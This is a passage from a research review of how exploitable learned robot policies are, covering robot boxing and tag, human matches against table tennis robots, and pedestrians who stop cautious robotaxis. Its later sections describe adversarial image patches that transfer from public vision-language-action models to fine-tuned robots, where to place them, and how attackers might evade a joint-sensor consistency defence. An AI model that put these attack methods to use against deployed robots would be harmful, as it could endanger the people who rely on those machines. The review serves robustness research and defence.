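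More search gave the Go programs some protection, but a fast-moving robot can't rely on it. A policy that issues commands fifty times a second has 20 milliseconds for each decision.

On the other hand, practising against a physical robot is much harder. The Go attackers could play their victim as often as they liked and ask its network for a move in any position. If an opponent has to practise on the real machine, 20 million steps take between four and five days of continuous play, or about four weeks if the robots need fifty seconds to get back into position after every ten-second bout. A defence that doubles the required training could therefore make an attack impractical. The defence would help little if the robot's policy were public, because the opponent could run the extra training in simulation.

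Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning to beat it. A robot with a frozen policy can't be updated during a match, but its owner could load a newly trained policy before the next match. An opponent would then have to check whether the old attack still worked.

### Fictitious self-play for boxers

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, avoids the cycles of ordinary self-play by making each player respond to the opponent's whole history. Suppose a goalkeeper has dived left in six of the first ten rounds. The kicker's best response is to shoot right. Once most of the kicker's shots have gone right, the keeper starts diving right, and the kicker eventually switches to the left. Both players keep changing sides, but the overall proportions approach 50–50, which is the equilibrium. The average policy over all the rounds is therefore safe for an opponent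 to know, although each player's latest choice is still easy to exploit.

Neural fictitious self-play gives each player two networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns the player's average strategy by imitating the first network's past actions, a form of behaviour cloning. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in January, used this method to train Unitree G1 humanoids to box. A revised version (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appeared in August under the same title.

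A humanoid that explores by trying random joint commands falls over before it learns to box. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded professional boxers and added mirror images of the recordings, which gave them about 30 minutes of movement. They trained one network to reproduce these movements on the robot, then compressed its skill into a decoder. The decoder takes the robot's current state and a code of 32 numbers and outputs target positions for 29 joints. The boxing policy chooses only the code, and the decoder turns it into a movement that the robot can usually perform without falling.

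The robots first practised hitting an opponent that stood still, with an adversarial motion prior to keep their movements close to the recordings. They then trained against each other using fictitious self-play. Robots trained with the final method won 69% of simulated bouts against boxers that trained with randomly chosen past opponents and 76% against boxers that always trained with the latest one. They won 93% against boxers that had the motion prior but chose joint positions directly, and every bout against boxers that chose joint positions directly without the prior. The January version describes each figure as an average over 20 bouts, which could not produce a value such as 68.52%. The August version gives the same figures but describes 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts.

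A bout ends when any part of a robot other than its feet touches the ground, so the win rates largely measure which robot stays upright. Boxers that skipped the practice against a standing opponent landed 5% of their punches in a separate test, yet they won 94% of bouts against boxers that chose joint positions directly. The final method's boxers also hit more often, landing 69% of their punches in the same test, compared with 42% for the best alternative trained with past opponents.

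### How far the equilibrium claim reaches

The January paper argues that this training converges to an approximate equilibrium, within an error ε. The argument assumes that the set of codes and the payoffs are bounded, and that each update comes within a limited distance of a best response. But the main difficulty is finding a good enough response through learning, and the paper does not measure ε. Since ε could be large, the argument doesn't show that the policy is safe to know.

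The equilibrium would also apply only to opponents that use the same decoder. The August version explicitly limits the game to movements that the decoder can produce. A rival team could train its robot to move in ways that the recorded boxers never did. Under the rules, the robot would lose at once if it lay down, but an odd standing posture might still work.

The average policy may also not learn a true average. According to the August version, training minimises the squared distance between its code and the recorded codes. If the past best responses dodged left half the time and right half the time, this would produce a code between the two, like the copy of a goalkeeper that stays in the middle, whereas a true average would choose each side half the time. The paper also gives two contradictory rules for mixing the policies during training. With its setting of 0.1, the formula uses the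 average policy for 10% of actions, while the printed algorithm uses it for about 90%. Fictitious play needs opponents to face mainly the average policy, so only the algorithm's rule fits the theory well.

Yin and colleagues also ran the policies on two real G1 robots, which stayed balanced while exchanging punches. Cameras tracked markers on each robot's pelvis, so the robots didn't have to locate each other with their own sensors. Yin and colleagues report no win rates for these bouts. The bouts show that the movements work on real hardware, but not how well the robots would cope with an unfamiliar opponent.

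Neither version describes training a new attacker against the finished boxer. No opponent in the tournament won more than about a third of its bouts against the final method. In an even game, this gives no positive lower bound on exploitability, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percentage points. Training a new attacker would take little compute, because the whole system trained on a single graphics card. The test would be most informative if the attacker could choose joint positions directly, perhaps starting from a policy that can already stand and box.

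### League training for a game of tag

In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated G1 humanoids to play tag in the MJTag environment. One policy plays both the pursuer and the evader, controls all 29 joints, and learns without recorded human movements to imitate. The pursuer wins by coming within half a metre of the evader, and a robot that falls or leaves the arena receives a penalty.

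The policy trains against a league of up to 32 of its own earlier versions. To focus training on opponents the policy still struggles to beat, the program chooses each opponent with a weight of (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the policy beats it. An opponent that the policy beats half the time (weight 0.25) therefore comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time (weight 0.01). Pursuing is much easier than evading, so the program also gives the policy more practice as the evader whenever evaders win less than half the time.

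The robots learned to lunge, dodge and dive. Hogg and colleagues measured progress with Elo ratings, which estimate strength from the results of games. The rating rose quickly and then stayed near 1,200 points above the untrained policy, which corresponds to an expected score of 99.9% against it. The ratings compared the policy only with earlier versions of itself, from a single training run. The robots often moved strangely, and Hogg and colleagues note that some of these movements may exploit errors in the simulator. They did not test the policy on real robots.

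An Elo rating can't measure exploitability, because it places every player on a single scale. If one player always chose rock, another paper and a third scissors, all three would have the same rating, yet each would lose every game to one of the others. MJTag showed some signs of this pattern. After the overall rating had levelled off, one later pursuer did better against earlier evaders, and some later evaders did better against earlier pursuers.

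These later versions in effect acted as attackers and showed that some of the earlier versions could be exploited. The final version had no successor to test it, and Hogg and colleagues did not train a separate attacker against it.

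## Human players against learned robots, 2024 to 2026

Most attackers in the earlier sections practised for millions of steps against a frozen victim. A person playing table tennis against a robot gets only a few games and can't read its software or rehearse in a simulator. But people can learn a lot from a few rallies, so matches between people and learned robots test how much an opponent can discover with very little practice.

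### Google DeepMind's table tennis robot

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm on rails that plays with 17 separately trained policies, such as a fast backhand or a forehand aimed to the left. Each time the opponent hits the ball, a controller picks one policy for the return. The policies did not change during matches, but the controller could adjust how often it used each one.

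Twenty-nine people who had never played the robot each played three games against it. A professional coach sorted them into skill levels. The robot couldn't serve, so the human always did, and neither side could win or lose a point on the serve.

| Players' level | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 7 of 7 | 72% |
| Intermediate | 6 of 11 | 50% |
| Advanced and above | 0 of 11 | 34% |

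The robot won the first game against every beginner and every intermediate player, so the five intermediate players who beat it must each have lost the first game and won the next two. If each first game against an intermediate player had been a coin toss, the robot would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning all 11. These players clearly did better in later games, but not necessarily because they had learned the robot's habits. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that many were still getting used to an unfamiliar paddle and a competitive setting, and several players called the robot loud and intimidating.

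Skilled players found that the robot was weak against underspin. A ball hit with underspin rotates backwards and can stay very low after it bounces. A safety limit kept the robot's paddle away from the table, so it often couldn't reach these balls. The robot also misread spin, and in tests before the study it recognised only 40% of underspin serves. During rallies, it returned about half of the balls with some underspin and almost none of those with heavy underspin, but it returned 60% of balls with a topspin of about 80 radians per second.

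Players who mentioned underspin in their comments after the second or third game were significantly more likely to have won their match. They were also more skilled, so it's unclear how much the discovery itself helped them win. Some intermediate players noticed gaps in the robot's abilities but couldn't exploit them.

The robot's weakness against underspin is a form of brittleness, because a player doesn't need to predict the robot's next shot to send it a ball it can't return. An earlier version was brittle in a more surprising way, doing poorly against beginners after several rounds of training on shots from mostly intermediate players. The researchers had to collect 5,800 more shots at beginner level. The robot was also predictable, though the study doesn't show how much this affected its results. The coach who refereed the matches named less predictable placement as one of the three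 most important improvements to make.

### Whether adapting to the opponent helped

The robot's controller also tried to learn about its opponent. It kept a number H_i for each policy i, which expressed how much it preferred that policy. For each rally shot, hand-written rules produced a shortlist, for example by looking for a policy that aimed at the opponent's weaker side. The controller then chose policy i from the shortlist with a probability proportional to

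exp(H_i + R_i),

where R_i is the estimated chance that policy i would return this particular ball. After the shot, it changed the preference for the policy it had used by

α(r − r̄)(1 − p_i).

Here r is 1 if the return landed on the table and 0 if it didn't, r̄ is the average of r so far, p_i is the probability of choosing policy i based on preferences alone, and α sets the size of the change. If the robot has returned half the balls so far, with p_i = 0.2 and α = 0.1, a good return raises the preference by 0.04 and a miss lowers it by the same amount. The controller carried these preferences from one game to the next and reset them for each new opponent.

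The preferences changed during matches, often by 50% or more for forehand policies but by only a few per cent for most backhand ones. It is less clear that the changes helped. The robot did worse against intermediate players in the second game and better in the third, which D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute to adaptation. However, they report no matches with the adaptation switched off, and results for individual players varied widely. One intermediate player lost the first two games and then won the third 11–2.

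The rule also rewards returning the ball rather than winning the point, so a weak return that the opponent smashes counts as a success. Some of the adaptation probably corrected errors left over from training in simulation, one of its two purposes, and would have helped against any opponent. The adaptation could do little about heavy underspin because the robot hardly ever returned balls hit that way.

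### How Sony AI trained Ace

Sony AI's robot Ace handles spin much better. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that Ace learned its strokes through reinforcement learning entirely in simulation, and that the policy then ran on the real robot without further training. During training, a second network evaluated the policy's actions using perfect information from the simulator, while the policy received only realistic sensor readings. This taught the policy to combine its sensor readings and predict the ball's path. The simulated rallies started from situations the team recorded in human play.

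Ace has eight joints, nine cameras that track the ball and three other systems that measure its spin. It responds in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite human player.

Sony AI also tried to make Ace hard for opponents to predict. According to its paper *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, one part of the system samples a skill for each shot, and the policy carries it out. The team chose Ace's serves separately, by searching a large set of motions for ones with high spin and speed.

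Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, distinguishes skill (how to hit the ball), tactics (where and how hard to hit it within a rally) and strategy (how to play over a whole match). He says most of Ace's reinforcement learning went into skill, and that its tactics and strategy could still improve.

### Ace's results from April 2025 to April 2026

Accounts of Ace's results often confuse games with matches. A match is several games, each usually played to 11 points. In April 2025, Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had each played for more than ten years and trained about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), the press summary of the team's paper in *Nature*. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* counts games, and gives seven wins out of 13 against elite players and one out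 of seven against professionals. Sony AI later wrote that Ace won its "first game" against a professional in December 2025, but the company must have meant Ace's first match.

Ace returned more than 75% of balls with spin of up to 450 radians per second, according to Sony AI (2026). It won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together won eight from theirs. In December 2025, Ace played four new opponents and beat both elite players and one of the two professionals.

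Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of 24 matches that Ace played between February and April 2026 against eight professionals with current or recent world rankings. Ace won 17 and beat seven of the eight players at least once. The table's last two columns give Ace's share of the points in the first and last match listed for each session.

| Player (best world ranking) | Date in 2026 | Ace's matches, won–lost | First match | Last match |
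|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (195) | 17 February | 3–0 | 67% | 63% |
| Shiomi (32) | 26 February | 3–1 | 69% | 66% |
| Ono (296) | 4 March | 0–3 | 42% | 33% |
| Shiomi, second session | 18 March | 2–0 | 56% | 79% |
| Okano (179) | 18 March | 2–0 | 69% | 88% |
| Kihara (13) | 25 March | 3–0 | 85% | 56% |
| Ryuzaki (99) | 25 March | 1–2 | 81% | 50% |
| Igarashi (211) | 25 March | 1–1 | 46% | 59% |
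| Hirano (5) | 21 April | 2–0 | 71% | 69% |

The first five sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won seven matches and lost three. Overall, it won 13 of 14 matches against women but only 4 of 10 against men. Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, guessed that Ace could rank among the top ten women but only around 50th among men. She thought a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence.

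### Whether the professionals learned to beat Ace

If players had learned to exploit Ace's habits, Ace's share of the points should have fallen as the players gained experience. Assuming Sony AI lists the matches in the order they were played, Ace's share fell between the first and last match in six of the nine sessions and rose in the other three. Chance alone would produce at least six falls about a quarter of the time, and the average fall was less than three percentage points, so the scores as a whole show little sign of learning.

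Some players may still have learned something. The two largest changes, in the matches against Kihara and Ryuzaki, both favoured the human. Ryuzaki lost the first listed match 3–11, 2–11 and then won the next two. Ryuzaki could have found a weakness or simply got used to playing a robot. Sony AI doesn't describe what Ryuzaki did differently.

Shiomi, the only professional with two sessions in the table, won one of four matches in February and neither of two matches 20 days later. Sony AI writes that it used a single policy network for all the matches, but it doesn't state whether the serves or the hardware changed between the two sessions.

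Hirano's interview suggests that Ace's habits were hard to find in a first meeting. Against people, she looks for signs of discouragement or nerves and guesses what the opponent expects, but she found nothing like that to read in Ace. She also found its shots hard to anticipate because it moves into position early, stops and then hits. But she had played only two matches, and might have noticed more after ten.

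The players most likely to know Ace's habits are those who have played it repeatedly. Sony AI's project page lists a coach, Yamato Kawamata, who has played against Ace since late 2023, and an elite player, Miyu Sasaki, who has returned for several matches since April 2025. Two other elite players, Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka, had already faced Ace when they took part in the December tournament. The page gives no results for any of these players, and Sony AI's announcement of the December results covers only the four new opponents.

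### Better play and lower exploitability

Ace improved considerably between April 2025 and early 2026, but the team changed many things in that time. The team doubled the policy network to about 4.5 million weights, added shots from the 2025 matches to the training data and introduced a reward for moving towards the ball earlier. The engineers removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot, fitted stronger motors to two joints and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. Ace could then hit harder and with more spin.

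Opponents helped with these improvements by exposing errors. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation of Ace's performance, says that new opponents sometimes "reveal flaws that weren't visible before". For example, harder smashes against stronger players showed that the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots. Correcting such an error makes the robot less brittle but doesn't make its choices harder to predict.

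Other changes were at least partly meant to make Ace less predictable. The new policy has nine skills, one for each combination of three directions and three types of spin, and samples from them during play. The team also changed its search for serves to favour unusual ones, and mirrored each serve so that Ace could use it from either side of the table. The version that played in April 2025 already varied its shots by switching between several networks.

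If Ace chose evenly among the nine skills, each choice would have log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of entropy. An opponent guessing only the direction would still be right a third of the time. Sony AI doesn't give the actual proportions or say whether they depend on the opponent's position. Ace also still had at least one habit when the *Nature* paper appeared. It tends to hit the ball earlier after the bounce than people do, even when stepping back from the table would work better. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, says this may limit the variety of its shots.

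A robot can win more matches without its policy becoming less exploitable. Suppose a robot wins 40% of its matches against newcomers and 10% against people who have practised against it for months. Stronger motors might raise these figures to 70% and 40%. But they would also raise the score that a perfect policy could guarantee on the same robot, so the robot's actual policy might fall just as far short of it. More varied shots might leave the robot's win rate against newcomers at 40% but raise its win rate against practised opponents from 10% to 30%. The eight professionals had never played Ace before their first session, so their matches mainly measure how well it does against newcomers.

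### A humanoid with separate strokes and strategy

Separating strokes from strategy makes it easier to tell what a robot's choices contribute. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Hitter to Player* with a Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid that boxed in *RoboStriker*. The robot first learned in simulation to return single balls to a requested point on the table. Two simulated robots then played rallies with randomly chosen targets, which improved the strokes on the kinds of ball another robot would produce. Finally, the researchers froze the strokes and used self-play to train a second policy, which aims each return at one of nine regions of the table. It chooses the region based on the ball's last five positions, both players' positions and its own previous target.

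In simulation, the learned strategy won 89% of points against an opponent that always aimed for the centre, 82% against one that chose regions at random, and 73% against one that always aimed as far from its opponent as possible. All used the same strokes, so the differences came entirely from placement.

The result against random placement shows that unpredictability is a limited defence. The player chose among nine regions with equal probability, so no opponent could predict its choice more than one time in nine on average, but it still lost 82% of the points. Many of its shots presumably went where the opponent could easily return them.

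The learned strategy was more predictable in these tests, because it always took the region it rated highest. It also tended to aim away from the opponent and from its own previous target. An opponent who noticed this could start moving towards the open side before the robot hit the ball. Dong and colleagues don't report training a new strategy against the finished one to test how exploitable it is.

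The real robot then played three games against one recreational player and won them 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. Its strokes were fixed, and it kept no lasting model of its opponent. If Dong and colleagues list the games in order, the human scored more points in each successive game, though three different scores would rise this way by chance one time in six. External systems tracked the ball and the human's position for the robot. The researchers' model of the ball ignores spin, so a more skilled opponent might find a weakness like the one in DeepMind's robot.

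### Near misses at KLASK

A robot can also lose repeatedly to a person for reasons that have little to do with its habits. KLASK is a tabletop game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a striker and tries to hit a ball into the other's goal. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a KLASK-playing robot for less than $2,500 and trained its policy in simulation by self-play against a pool of earlier versions. The robot played ten games against a recreational player and won only the third game.

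The robot often moved its striker at the right speed and in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres. The striker lags about 0.4 centimetres behind the magnet under the board when the magnet changes direction, and errors in the estimated positions add to this. Stopping the striker from its top speed of half a metre per second takes another 2 centimetres, so the policy has to plan each hit slightly ahead.

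Imprecise hitting explains the robot's losses better than predictability does. The human won the last seven games in a row, but the other statistics don't suggest that they had learned to exploit the robot. The robot's average possession was 43.5% in the first two games and 42.6% in the last seven, and the final game was the longest. The ten games together lasted only about five minutes, which left the human little time to study the robot.

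### Repeated matches against an unchanged robot

To test whether people can learn to exploit a robot, researchers would have to track the same players' results over many games against it. The robot would have to stay unchanged throughout, including its policy, serves, hardware and any layer that adapts to opponents. None of these teams reports such an experiment.

The game should also require both sides to respond to each other. D'Ambrosio and colleagues contrast table tennis with drone racing, where a learned policy had earlier beaten human champions on a fixed track known in advance. They describe that contest as a head-to-head time trial. A pilot would have fewer opportunities to exploit the drone's habits in that format.

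A comparison group would help separate learning a particular robot's habits from getting used to robots in general. One group could always play the same policy, while the other played a different but equally strong policy in each session. Both would get used to the equipment, the speed and the noise, but only the first could learn one policy's habits. If the first group improved more, the researchers could switch it to an unfamiliar policy of the same strength. If the extra improvement then disappeared, it must have depended on knowing the old policy.

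A player's improvement would be detectable sooner from points than from match results. When the sides are evenly matched, the difference between a player's share of the points in two samples of n points each has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). A rise from 50% to 60% equals two standard errors when each sample has 200 points. Ace's 24 matches against professionals averaged about 37 points each, so one player would need about 11 matches to supply both samples. Detecting the same rise in the share of matches won would take 400 matches.

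Players looking for weaknesses on their own might miss some that a trained attacker would find. As with the attack on Go programs, a robot's developers could train an attacker against their own policy in simulation and teach its tactics to a human player, as long as a person could play the shots. Sony AI already has people who come back to play Ace, so to try this it would mainly need to stop improving the robot for a few weeks.

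## Robots in public places and robots built on public models, 2018 to 2026

A table tennis player has to learn how a robot behaves during play, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car already knows the most useful thing about its behaviour, that it stops for people. If a robot's policy comes from a public model, an attacker can also skip most of the observation by downloading a closely related policy.

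### The car that always gives way

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Adam Millard-Ball, 2018) models an encounter between a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as a game of chicken. Each does best by going first, but the worst result for both is that neither gives way. The table gives illustrative payoffs, the pedestrian's first and the car's second. Going first is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a collision has a far lower payoff for the pedestrian than for the car.

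| | Car gives way | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −999, −99 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the car drives on with probability q, a pedestrian who steps out can expect

(1 − q) − 999q = 1 − 1,000q,

while one who waits gets 0. Stepping out therefore pays only if q is below 0.1%. With a human driver who has a 1% chance of being distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop, the pedestrian can expect −9 and should wait. With a car that always stops, q is zero and stepping out earns 1 every time. The car then never gets to go first when a pedestrian wants to cross.

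Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to behave with impunity around such cars. He predicted that this could encourage neighbourhoods designed for walking, but could also slow the cars down in cities and make people less keen to adopt them.

The guard in the section on patrols gained by committing publicly to a random schedule, and in theory a car could do the same. If it drove on 0.2% of the time when a pedestrian stepped out, the pedestrian's expected payoff would be −1, so anyone who knew the odds would wait. But some people, such as a child or someone who hadn't seen the car, would step out anyway. If this happened once in 10,000 encounters, the car would deliberately hit a person about once in five million encounters. Leaving a door unguarded on a random night hurts nobody directly, but the car's threat works only if the car sometimes carries it out. Designers therefore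 have good reason to make the car stop every time and accept that people can exploit it.

### What people do around robotaxis

People have exploited the caution of driverless cars on real streets. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, a passenger there filmed two men standing in front of her Waymo taxi, which stayed still while they asked for her phone number. They did not need a model of the car's policy in either case, because its response was easy to guess.

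These few filmed incidents show that people can stop a driverless car at will, but they don't test Millard-Ball's prediction, which is about ordinary pedestrians who want to cross. To test it, researchers would have to compare how often people step out in front of driverless cars and in front of human drivers, at the same crossings and in similar traffic.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its cars more assertive, which the company considered necessary for busy streets in San Francisco. The change is evidence that too much caution causes problems, but those problems may not come from pedestrians, because a hesitant car also loses its turn to other drivers at junctions and when changing lanes.

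A car can be more assertive without putting anyone at greater risk. It can set off sooner when the way is clear, or use legible motion to show early that it is about to go, and still brake for anyone in its path. This should help with pedestrians who are unsure who will go first, but it will not deter someone who steps out knowing that the car will brake.

### Public models as ready-made copies

Many robots that handle objects now run policies adapted from published vision-language-action models. A laboratory can download a model such as OpenVLA, whose parameters are public, and fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations of its own tasks. An attacker can download the same model. Wang, Li and Xu (2026) warn in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* that an attack developed on the public version is likely to work on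 fine-tuned versions too, even if the attacker has never seen their parameters or private training data.

Some disturbances computed on copied CartPole policies also worked on the originals. Most of the recent work uses adversarial patches, which are images that make a policy fail when they appear in the robot's camera view. Someone using a patch has to put an object where the robot will see it but, unlike the CartPole attackers, doesn't have to break into the robot's software.

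In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed adversarial patches using OpenVLA and tested them on other models without using any information about those models' parameters or training. The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of manipulation tasks, with 400 attempts per model. One version of OpenVLA-OFT, which is built on OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe, was trained on all four groups. Its success rate fell from 98% without a patch to 6% with one covering about 5% of the image. The average success rate of four other versions, each fine-tuned for a single group, fell from 97% to 44%.

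These figures are for a well-informed attacker. Lu and colleagues made the patch using a public version of OpenVLA already fine-tuned on one of the LIBERO groups, so the attacker's model and some of the victims had learned similar tasks. They also made a patch using the general version of OpenVLA and real-world recordings. With that patch, success was 40% for the jointly trained victim and 62% for the separately trained ones. The paper labels these results "physical", but the victims were performing simulated tasks.

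The patches were much less effective against an unrelated model. π0, which has a different design and different training data, still completed 86% of tasks with the first patch and 84% with the second, compared with 92% without a patch. A drop of six points in 400 attempts is probably more than chance. But in another of Lu and colleagues' tests, a patch of random noise cut OpenVLA's success rate by about five points, so much of the effect on π0 may come from having any distracting object in view.

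*Hidden in Plain Sight* includes a similar test on π0-FAST, a variant of π0. The model failed 26% of the time with a patch made using Lu and colleagues' method, 21% with an ordinary picture and 14.5% with no patch.

### Why related models share weaknesses

Lu and colleagues attribute transfer to similarities in how the models represent images. They assume that if the attacker's model represents an image by the vector z, the victim represents it by zA + e, where A is a fixed matrix and e is a remainder. If a patch changes the attacker's representation by Δz, it must then change the victim's by at least

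σ‖Δz‖ − ε,

where σ is the smallest factor by which A can stretch or shrink a vector, and ε is the most that the patch can change the remainder. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 1, a change of size 10 in the attacker's model guarantees a change of at least 4 in the victim's.

Lu and colleagues fitted such a matrix, and it explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's representations. This suggests that the two models have a lot in common, but it doesn't determine σ or ε. If σ is close to zero, the bound guarantees nothing. Even a large change in how a model represents an image won't necessarily make the robot fail, so the success rates are better evidence of transfer than the bound.

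### Transfer to unrelated models

A later attack transferred much better between different designs. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prepared two patches on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a kind of policy that also learns to predict how a scene will change. They then tried the patches on four other policies, two of them vision-language-action models. The table gives success rates across 400 simulated attempts, using one of the two patches. The random patch was the same size and in the same place.

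| Victim | No patch | Random patch | Prepared patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 42% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% |

The random patch accounts for 17 of the 69 percentage points that π0 lost. The other 52 points show that a public model can help an attacker even if the victim wasn't built on it.

The position of the patch made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues put a 25-centimetre square patch under the object that the robot had to move, π0 succeeded in 24% of attempts. When they placed the same patch elsewhere on the table, it succeeded in 50% to 77%. They also adapted Lu and colleagues' method to FastWAM and put the resulting patch under the object, and π0 succeeded in 49% of attempts. The weak transfer to π0 in the earlier tests may therefore be partly due to the patch's position and the model the attacker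 started from, as well as the attack method.

An attacker who can choose where to place the patch can also choose which part of a task goes wrong. In six tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. Across the five policies, the robot completed the task in only 10 of 300 attempts. In 253 of the 290 failures, it had already handled the first object correctly.

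### Attacks on real robots

The evidence from real robots is much thinner. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times with a patch in view, and the robot failed every time. Liu and colleagues report that both of their printed patches disrupted a real robot's work, but the article itself gives no success rates. These tests show that a patch can still work when it is printed and seen through a real camera under real lighting, but they don't show how often.

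*Hidden in Plain Sight* describes a demonstration in which a robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the experimenters placed a printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. Because nothing else changed, the patch probably caused the arm to stop, though the demonstration covered only one arm and one task.

The attacker in that paper can also query the victim model instead of using a related one. With the standard settings, preparing a patch takes 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 in total. In simulation, the resulting patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to between 79% and 86%, and π0-FAST's from 14.5% to 100%.

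If each query required showing a real robot a new picture for one second, preparing one patch would take 57 hours. The attack is more realistic against a model that accepts images over a network.

All these attacks use a patch to create a situation that the policy handles badly. They don't show that a public model can predict a fine-tuned robot's next move. Fine-tuning is meant to change what the robot does, so to predict its moves, an attacker would probably have to record the robot and fine-tune the public model on those recordings. Starting from a closely related model should reduce the number of recordings needed, but none of these papers tested this.

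### Checking the camera against the joints

Wang and colleagues found a common effect of transferable patches, which distort how the model represents the robot itself. Some patches produce internal features like those of a robot arm, as if a second arm had appeared in the picture. Others suppress the features of the real arm. A patch cannot change the sensors in the robot's joints, so the robot can use them to check the model's interpretation of the camera image.

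The defence first uses the joint angles, the known shape of the arm and the position of the camera to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then divides the image into tiles and measures how closely the model's features for each tile resemble those of a robot. The mismatch is

D = √(Σ w_k d_k²),

where w_k is tile k's share of the total resemblance and d_k is its distance from the nearest tile where the arm should be. If all the resemblance falls on the real arm, D is zero. If 10% falls on a patch eight tiles away, D is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5. When D exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the tiles outside the arm that contribute most to the mismatch and hides them from the model until D falls below the threshold or it has hidden as many tiles as its limit allows. The model needs no further training.

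In simulation, Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on OpenVLA and four on π0. For every attack on either model, attacked images had a higher mismatch than clean ones at least 95% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Across the four groups of tasks, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rates under attack from 0–10% to 40–75%. Its success without an attack hardly changed, so the defence did not seem to hide much that the robot needed.

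They also tested a real arm that had to pick up a toy duck and put it in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attempts. The improvement from 5 to 16 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covered only one task and one kind of patch.

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to keep the mismatch small. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the mismatch score to the attacker's objective. The patch still worked when they gave the score little weight, but the defence detected it. Giving the score enough weight to avoid detection made the patch about as harmless as random noise. This is a better test than most defences in earlier sections received, but it used variations of a single attack against OpenVLA on one group of simulated tasks.

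Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence could miss an attack that changes how the model sees an object but not how it sees the robot. They expect such attacks to transfer less well between tasks, because the attacker may need to know which objects the robot will handle. They did not test the defence against the patches of Liu and colleagues, which lie under a chosen object and transferred well to other groups of tasks. It is therefore unclear whether the defence would detect these patches.

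The defence would have a different problem in a contest between identical robots, because one of the attacks it detects is a second robot arm added to the scene. In a football match between humanoids of the same make, it might flag real opponents as an attack and hide them from the robot playing against them.

### Obtaining the policy itself

An attacker who obtained the victim's own policy would not need to rely on transfer. Nobody appears to have publicly documented extracting the learned policy of a robot in commercial service, either by querying it or by observing its behaviour. The policies successfully copied in earlier sections were for computer tasks, simulated bodies or a single avoidance skill. The lack of a public record doesn't prove that extraction is impossible, since a thief would have little reason to publish and an owner might never find out.

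An attacker can also tamper with a shared base model before the robot is built. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large models, describes how a weakness planted in a published model can carry over to the robots that use it. An attacker who planted the weakness would not need to watch the robot to learn how to trigger it.

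An attacker could also buy an identical robot, practise against it in private and try to read its software. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1, the humanoid used for boxing and table tennis in earlier sections. The flaw gave an attacker full control of the robot's computer, which could let them search for the files that contain the policy, although the disclosure was about taking over robots, not copying what they had learned.

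How much an opponent learns by buying a robot depends on whose policy the victim runs. If the victim uses the manufacturer's policy, the bought robot may contain the same one, at least until the next update. A football team that trains its own policy and loads it onto a G1 is better protected, because a rival who buys a G1 gets the same body but not the team's policy. To get the policy, the rival would have to take one of the team's robots or break into its computers.
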